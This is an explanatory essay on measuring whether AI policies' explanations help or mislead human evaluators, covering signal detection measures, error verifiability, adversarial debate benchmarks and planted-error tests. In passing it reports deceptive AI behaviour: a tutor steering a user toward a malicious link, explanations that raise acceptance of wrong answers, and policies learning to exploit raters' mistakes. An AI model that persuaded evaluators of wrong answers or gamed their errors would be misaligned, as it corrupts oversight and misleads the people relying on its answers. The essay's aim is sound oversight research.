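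Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual questions. Suggested answers helped with long stories because people knew what to look for and could find the relevant passage. Suggestions did harm when checking them was tedious. Some people who could have worked through a nested true-or-false expression on their own took a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

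Help can also direct people to the wrong thing. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had the model break each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer the ones it was unsure about. This seemed to help with questions that required several facts, since people could look up each one. But it failed on every transcript that might have involved deception. In one of these, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model produced ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

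Quotations help raters only if they read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people treated the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, software ensured that every quotation appeared word for word on the web page. This rules out invented evidence, but the quotations selected could still leave out the other side.

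Checking also takes evaluators' time, which developers usually pay for. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compares the two kinds of help for people who report illegal content under European law. One system sets out arguments and legal considerations without a conclusion, and the other gives an explained verdict. The researchers predict that the arguments will lead to better decisions when the AI is wrong, but that the verdict will lead to faster and about equally accurate decisions when the AI is right.

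### When agreeing with the assistant pays

Agreeing more often with an assistant that is usually right will normally improve the average rating, even if it also spreads the assistant's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people checking whether court cases met the requirements for a judgment against a party who had not responded. People without help did worse than the assistant on every requirement. Those with help caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

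Jain and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation of when this holds. Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. If these effects held for other sentences, showing the verdict would improve average accuracy whenever the assistant was right more than 53% of the time, and would do better than showing quotations when it was right more than about 74% of the time. The effects would probably shrink on easier sentences, where raters need less help, but the conclusion is plausible. Jain and colleagues also found that some other kinds of help did better than quotations where the assistant was more confident.

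This is a good argument for showing verdicts to someone who has to make a decision today, but a weaker one about ratings for training. A rater who always agrees with the assistant is exactly as accurate as the assistant, so the developer could use the assistant's verdicts without paying the rater. Across the full set of sentences, even raters with help did no better than the assistant alone.

Shared advice also makes evaluators' mistakes more alike. If three people each judge correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If all three follow the same assistant, the vote is no more accurate than one of them alone. Quotations seem to leave evaluators fairly independent. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, individual raters with quotations judged about 75% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, and a majority vote was correct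 on about 85%.

A more serious problem arises when a policy trains on the ratings, because it can learn to trigger any consistent mistake that evaluators adopt from the assistant. If the assistant never detects outdated statistics, for example, the policy can get high ratings by using them. The court documents were a safer case because nobody had trained a model to write filings that the assistant would approve.

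## How to measure whether explanations inform or mislead

To tell whether a policy's explanations inform or mislead evaluators, a developer has to include answers known to be wrong and find out how evaluators would have rated each answer without its explanation.

### The basic experiment

The developer takes questions with known answers and collects roughly equal numbers of the policy's correct and wrong answers. Each answer has two versions, with and without the policy's explanation. Evaluators rate them under the time limit they would have in training. No evaluator sees both versions of the same answer, because they would remember their first verdict. The developer then compares the ratings with the benchmark, which stands in for the full-information judgement and could be an answer key or the verdict of experts without a time limit.

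Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They selected the official answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 commonsense questions. GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer, and people rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

| Questions about | Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
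| Social situations | None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Social situations | In favour | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Everyday knowledge | None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| Everyday knowledge | In favour | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |

The arguments changed the average rating by 0.1 points on one set of questions and not at all on the other, so a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that they did nothing. But the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers shrank by more than 40% on both sets, because the arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers and lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for an obvious answer, readers start to doubt that it is obvious.

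The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the difference may be due to different raters, but that wouldn't easily explain why ratings of correct and wrong answers moved in opposite directions. When 17 language models rated the same answers, the arguments raised their ratings of both correct and wrong ones. A developer who used only model judges would have missed the drop in human ratings of correct answers.

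If the policy gives a verdict as well as reasons, the experiment also needs a condition with the verdict alone, because people may believe the verdict whatever the reasons. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) describes a study in which 1,192 people rated how far they believed true and false headlines, before and after a model labeled each one true or false. Some people saw only a deceptive verdict, and others saw the same kind of verdict with deceptive reasons. The difference between these groups shows what the reasons added.

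### Sensitivity and acceptance bias

An explanation can change how well evaluators tell correct answers from wrong ones, or only how readily they accept any answer, right or wrong. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems.

In this theory, each answer gives the evaluator some amount of evidence that it is correct, and the evaluator accepts it if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Correct answers tend to give more evidence than wrong ones, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The position of the threshold, written c, measures acceptance bias. Let H be the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, and F the false positive rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

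d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive c means the evaluator is reluctant to accept answers, and a negative c means they accept readily.

Suppose evaluators who see no explanation accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The policy can explain its answers in style A or style B.

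| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Style A | 85% | 25% | 1.71 | −0.18 |
| Style B | 85% | 70% | 0.51 | −0.78 |

Both styles raise the acceptance of correct answers by 25 points, so an experiment that included only correct answers would not show the difference between them. Style A more than triples sensitivity, while Style B leaves it unchanged and makes evaluators more likely to accept any answer, correct or not.

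Accuracy can hide the harm from a misleading explanation style when most answers are correct. If 90% of the policy's answers are correct, evaluators judge 60% of them correctly without explanations, 84% with style A and 79.5% with style B. Style B looks like a large improvement because it leads evaluators to accept more answers, and most of the answers are correct. An evaluator who accepted every answer unread would reach 90%. If only half of the answers are correct, style B lowers accuracy from 60% to 57.5%. Elasky and colleagues reported macro-F1 instead of accuracy for this reason.

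Style B may harm training even though it leaves sensitivity unchanged. If an accepted answer earns 1 point and a rejected one 0, correct answers earn on average 0.20 points more than wrong ones without explanations, 0.60 more with style A and only 0.15 more with style B. A developer should therefore report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers along with d′.

The formulas fail when an evaluator accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses the common fix of adding 0.5 to the number of accepted answers and 1 to the total number of answers. An evaluator who accepts all 20 correct answers then gets a rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

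They also assume that the evidence varies as much among correct answers as among wrong ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a more general measure,

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (s × z(H) − z(F)),

where s is the spread of the evidence for wrong answers divided by the spread for correct ones. If s were 0.8, sensitivity would be 0.50 without explanations and 0.34 with style B, so style B would have made evaluators worse at telling answers apart. A developer can estimate s by asking evaluators how confident they are, instead of only whether they accept.

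With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, each rated once, the 95% margin of error on each d′ in the table is about 0.35 to 0.4. This sample is large enough to detect style A's effect on d′ but not to show that style B has none.

### Error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a single score for how well a model's explanations help people judge its answers, which they call error verifiability. An evaluator judges each answer without the explanation and again with it, or two evaluators do one each. Let G be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let c₀ be 1 if the verdict without the explanation is right, and c_j be 1 if the verdict with the explanation is right. The score averages c_j over four groups of answers:

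v_FP = E[c_j | G = 0, c₀ = 0]

v_TN = E[c_j | G = 0, c₀ = 1]

v_FN = E[c_j | G = 1, c₀ = 0]

v_TP = E[c_j | G = 1, c₀ = 1]

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

E[c_j | …] is the average of c_j over the answers that meet the conditions after the bar. v_FP is how often the evaluator, shown the explanation, rejects a wrong answer that looked right without it, and v_TN is how often the evaluator still rejects a wrong answer that already looked wrong. The other two are how often the evaluator accepts a correct answer, the first for answers that looked wrong without the explanation and the second for those that looked right.

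With equal weights, evaluators can't earn a good score by always agreeing with a model that is usually correct. An evaluator scores 0.5 by accepting everything, by rejecting everything, or by ignoring the explanations and repeating every earlier verdict.

A score above 0.5 doesn't show that the explanations helped, because evaluators can also score above 0.5 by judging the bare answers twice. Suppose that an evaluator's verdict with the explanation is independent of their verdict without it. Style A then scores 0.80 and style B 0.575, while judging the bare answers twice, equally independently, would score 0.60. Style B is therefore worse than no explanation in this case, which only the comparison with a repeated judgement shows.

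#### Raters and data

Zhu and colleagues took 200 questions from each of five test sets, two of mathematics and three of factual knowledge, and used three small AI models as raters. To check that the models resemble people, they had 19 students judge answers to 40 competition problems, with about three minutes for each. The students were right on 83.6% of the answers without explanations and 80.9% of those with them, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of the models' quick verdicts rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when explanations were added. Zhu and colleagues infer that explanations help raters who start out weak. However, they had chosen the 40 answers so that models' quick verdicts were wrong on half of them without explanations, which largely accounts for the models' low starting accuracy.

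Because of this comparison, they let the AI raters reason before judging a bare answer but not before judging an explained one. With this setup, agreement between models and people was about 0.5 in each setting, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They call this high, which seems generous.

#### What training did to the score

Zhu and colleagues followed two small models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through the stages of their training. Accuracy rose steeply, by 56 points for Tulu on school mathematics. Between the first and last stages, v_bal also rose for both models on all four test sets reported in full, by 0.05 to 0.13. These results are more favourable than the paper's own description, which says that v_bal changed little. Most of the rise in v_bal came when the models learned from example answers.

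The evidence for harm is stronger for the next training stage, in which the models learned from preferences between pairs of answers. After this training, raters were less likely in all eight cases to keep rejecting a wrong answer once they had read its explanation. On school mathematics, Tulu's v_FP fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made every explanation more fluent and so removed cues that had helped raters spot wrong answers.

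They also compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. A low score may mean that a model's explanations are misleading, or only that its few mistakes are difficult to spot. Qwen3, for example, was right on 98% of the competition problems, so half of its score there depends on the remaining 2%, which are probably its hardest cases.

#### What raised the score

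Most of the obvious remedies did little. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in a formal style, or more concisely. The results were mixed, and on school mathematics all three rewrites lowered the score for all three models tested. Making the least confident answers sound less certain usually raised the score by less than 0.02, and making every answer sound uncertain worked about as well. Choosing among five answers by length, number of steps, or the model's confidence did not consistently raise the score.

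Two methods raised v_bal, each on one kind of question. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a small model compares an answer with other answers to the same question, identifies where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation so that doubtful steps look doubtful, without changing the final answer. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 on mathematics but not consistently on factual questions. In "oracle-rephrase", a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each claim, and the rewritten explanation has a visible note beside any claim that is false or that the checker could not verify. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 on factual questions.

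Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations become easier to judge when they contain new outside information, and that restyling them is not enough. Their results support this, but the fact-checking notes are close to an assistant's verdicts. The raters were smaller models than the checker and may simply have adopted its verdicts. No people judged the rewritten explanations.

### Further tests

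The basic experiment suits the distance view best. The other views of evaluator error call for evidence that it does not collect.

**The same answer in different styles.** Someone who counts any gain from presentation as an error needs to know how much ratings change when only the presentation changes. A language model can rewrite the answers, but it tends to change other things too. For reward models, *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting each answer twice, once to change one attribute and once to change it back. The developer then compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites. Both contain side effects of rewriting, so these roughly cancel.

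*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that changing the rating format shifted automatic judges' scores but left their ranking of the texts almost unchanged. This shift in scores would matter to a developer who keeps every answer rated 7 or higher, but not to one who only compares answers.

Zhu and colleagues' rewrites show why results should be split by whether the answer was correct. For Llama3.1-8B on school mathematics, the concise rewrite lowered v_FP by 0.19 and v_FN by 0.14, so raters caught fewer of the wrong answers that had looked right and accepted fewer of the correct answers that had looked wrong. The rewriting model was supposed to remove only redundancy, but it apparently removed some useful content.

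In RLHF, evaluators usually judge which of two answers is better, so the experiment should have them do the same. A developer can pair a correct answer with a wrong one and show evaluators the pair with explanations for both, for only one, or for neither. Explaining only one answer can reverse the evaluators' ranking, as in the example of the two proofs.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision-makers, points out that one-sided and two-sided tests measure different things. A judge can move towards a single argument without being able to assess it, but a judge who hears two has to work out which is stronger. A judge who can't may find them equally convincing and barely move. A small shift may therefore reflect either robustness or an inability to compare the arguments, and only the benchmark can distinguish the two.

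Evaluators who read arguments for and against an answer may still do worse than those who read no argument. When people saw both arguments in a study by Palta and colleagues, the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers was 0.97 points for the social questions and 1.46 for the others, compared with 1.76 and 1.94 when people saw no argument.

**An adversary that argues for wrong answers.** The wrong answers in the basic experiment are honest mistakes. To test whether a way of explaining fails for wrong answers, a developer also needs a model that tries to defend them. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, have a model argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. Their measure is the agent score difference:

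ASD = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. The larger it is, the more a model gains by telling the truth.

They introduced the measure because a method in which the judge believes whatever the model says would score well on judge accuracy. Current models usually choose to argue for the correct answer, so such a judge would be right most of the time without overseeing anything. In the example of the two styles, if the adversary's wrong answers are accepted as often as the policy's honest mistakes, and acceptance rates are treated as the judge's probabilities, the measure is 0.41 without explanations, 1.22 with style A and 0.19 with style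 B.

In a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems, one persuasive message from a model gave the truth no more of an advantage than the judge's unaided opinion did. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who used this setup to represent RLHF, acknowledge that the results depend on how well current models can lie when told to. A trained adversary, like the sneaky prover of Kirchner and colleagues, would be a stricter but more expensive test.

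An explanation can lead evaluators to the right verdict through an invented quotation, and none of the tests above would detect it. A method like the claim check in oracle-rephrase could find such cases. A model lists every claim in an explanation, and a checker marks each as correct, incorrect or not verifiable. The developer can then count the false claims separately for correct and wrong answers, without showing evaluators the checker's marks. Unlike a list of forbidden strategies, this method would also catch the honest mistake in the proof with the swapped limits, provided the checker knows when a swap is allowed. To catch selective omission like that of McKenna's historian, the checker would also need the source and have to look for relevant facts that the explanation leaves out.

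**Accuracy lost by explaining.** Suppose a policy solves 80 problems out of 100 when it doesn't have to explain its answers. At the acceptance rates given earlier, evaluators accept 48 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. If explaining in style A lowers the policy's score to 70, they accept 59.5 correct answers and 7.5 wrong ones, so the explanations are worth the loss. They remain worthwhile as long as the policy solves at least 68 problems. Below that, evaluators accept more wrong answers than they did without explanations, and at 56 or fewer they also accept fewer correct ones. The calculation leaves out the evaluators' time, which the developer should also record. With a separate translator of the kind that Kim and Lee trained, the loss is easy to measure as the difference in accuracy between the solver's answers and the translated ones.

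### When there is no answer key

Many tasks that need human raters have no answer key. A developer can wait for outcomes, ask experts or plant errors, but each method can distort the measurement differently.

Evaluators can rate advice when they receive it and again after seeing what happened. If ratings of explained advice fall more in hindsight than ratings of unexplained advice, the explanations inflated the first ratings. Since waiting for outcomes is slow, *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating them and collecting feedback afterwards. The evaluator then doesn't have to predict the consequences, a prediction the AI's own answer may have distorted. The paper argues from theory that hindsight generally reduces misalignment. But a simulated outcome is only as accurate as the simulator, and a policy could learn to exploit the simulator's errors just as it can exploit a rater's.

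Experts can agree and still be wrong. *Quality Action Assurance* (2026) studied medical examiners who assessed students in virtual reality. Their agreement ranged from substantial to near-perfect, yet 73 of the 120 transcripts of their reasoning contained at least one factual error, and some errors changed a student's grade. Panels of AI judges showed the same problem in *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems. Replacing one judge with another hardly changed the models' scores, although each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it was given from nearly all the models.

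An unreliable panel can distort the results more when its mistakes resemble the evaluators'. Suppose there are 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. If the panel mislabels a random tenth of them, the measured sensitivity for style A falls from 1.71 to 1.30, which understates the benefit but doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose instead that style B's explanations mislead the panel into accepting 40 of the 70 wrong answers that the evaluators accepted. Those 40 then count as correct, and the measured sensitivity for style B rises from 0.51 to 1.24, which makes a misleading style look informative.

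Planted errors avoid this problem, since the developer knows where they are, but good ones are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes inserting 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first set was so obvious that AI models found them all. Better errors often came from deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Some planted errors also turn out not to be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 of its planted errors and judged 33 valid, two not really wrong and five ambiguous.

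The experiment also needs unaltered answers. In *EngTrace*, a judge gets credit for catching a planted defect only if it flags the altered step and accepts the original step. Otherwise, a judge that flags everything would get full marks.

When a planted error changes the result, the explanation has to change to match, or the contradiction will reveal the error. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studies systems that answer questions by writing database queries. The researchers altered a query, ran it, and had the model rewrite its answer to fit the new result. Checks by an AI judge held back 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, but the full system held back only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. A developer who tested only with planted errors would therefore probably overestimate how many real errors evaluators catch.

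### Repeating the measurement during training

A result from before training may not hold afterwards, so a developer should repeat the experiment at several points during training. As the model improves, it stops making its easier mistakes. If evaluators then catch a smaller share of its errors, the explanations may have become more misleading, or the remaining errors may be harder to catch. Counting only the questions that the model got wrong at both of the points being compared, as Wen and colleagues did, avoids this ambiguity.

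A single score can hide a change in acceptance bias. On competition mathematics, Tulu's v_bal rose from 0.69 to 0.78 over its full training. Raters who read the fully trained model's explanations accepted many more of its correct answers (v_FN rose from 0.40 to 0.74), but they also accepted more of its wrong ones (v_FP fell from 0.72 to 0.61 and v_TN from 0.94 to 0.87). Part of the apparent gain therefore resembles style B.

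Asking evaluators how confident they are will not necessarily expose the problem. After training, Wen and colleagues' question-answering model led evaluators to accept more of its wrong answers with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. A developer who discarded uncertain ratings would have kept many of these mistakes.

Evaluators also change over time. The raters in the study by Jain and colleagues improved with practice. If the ratings without explanations come from an early month and those with explanations from a later one, improvement from practice could be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. Jain and colleagues launched the studies in each round at the same time to reduce such effects. A developer who wants to know what training will do should also include people who have already rated hundreds of answers from the same policy, since they may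 have learned to distrust its style or grown used to it.

To guess how a more capable policy would fare, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure how persuasive each model is overall, then check whether the advantage of arguing for the truth grows or shrinks with persuasiveness. The advantage grew in debates and after single persuasive messages, and showed no clear trend in consultancy. With only one judge and five models, these results can at best indicate the direction of the trend.

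The measurement can also lose its value if developers use it to make choices. Someone who tests ten versions of a policy and keeps the one with the highest sensitivity will tend to pick a version that was lucky with those questions and raters, and should test it again on new ones. If the score becomes part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit the raters who produce it. The check then needs questions, raters and adversaries that were not used in training.
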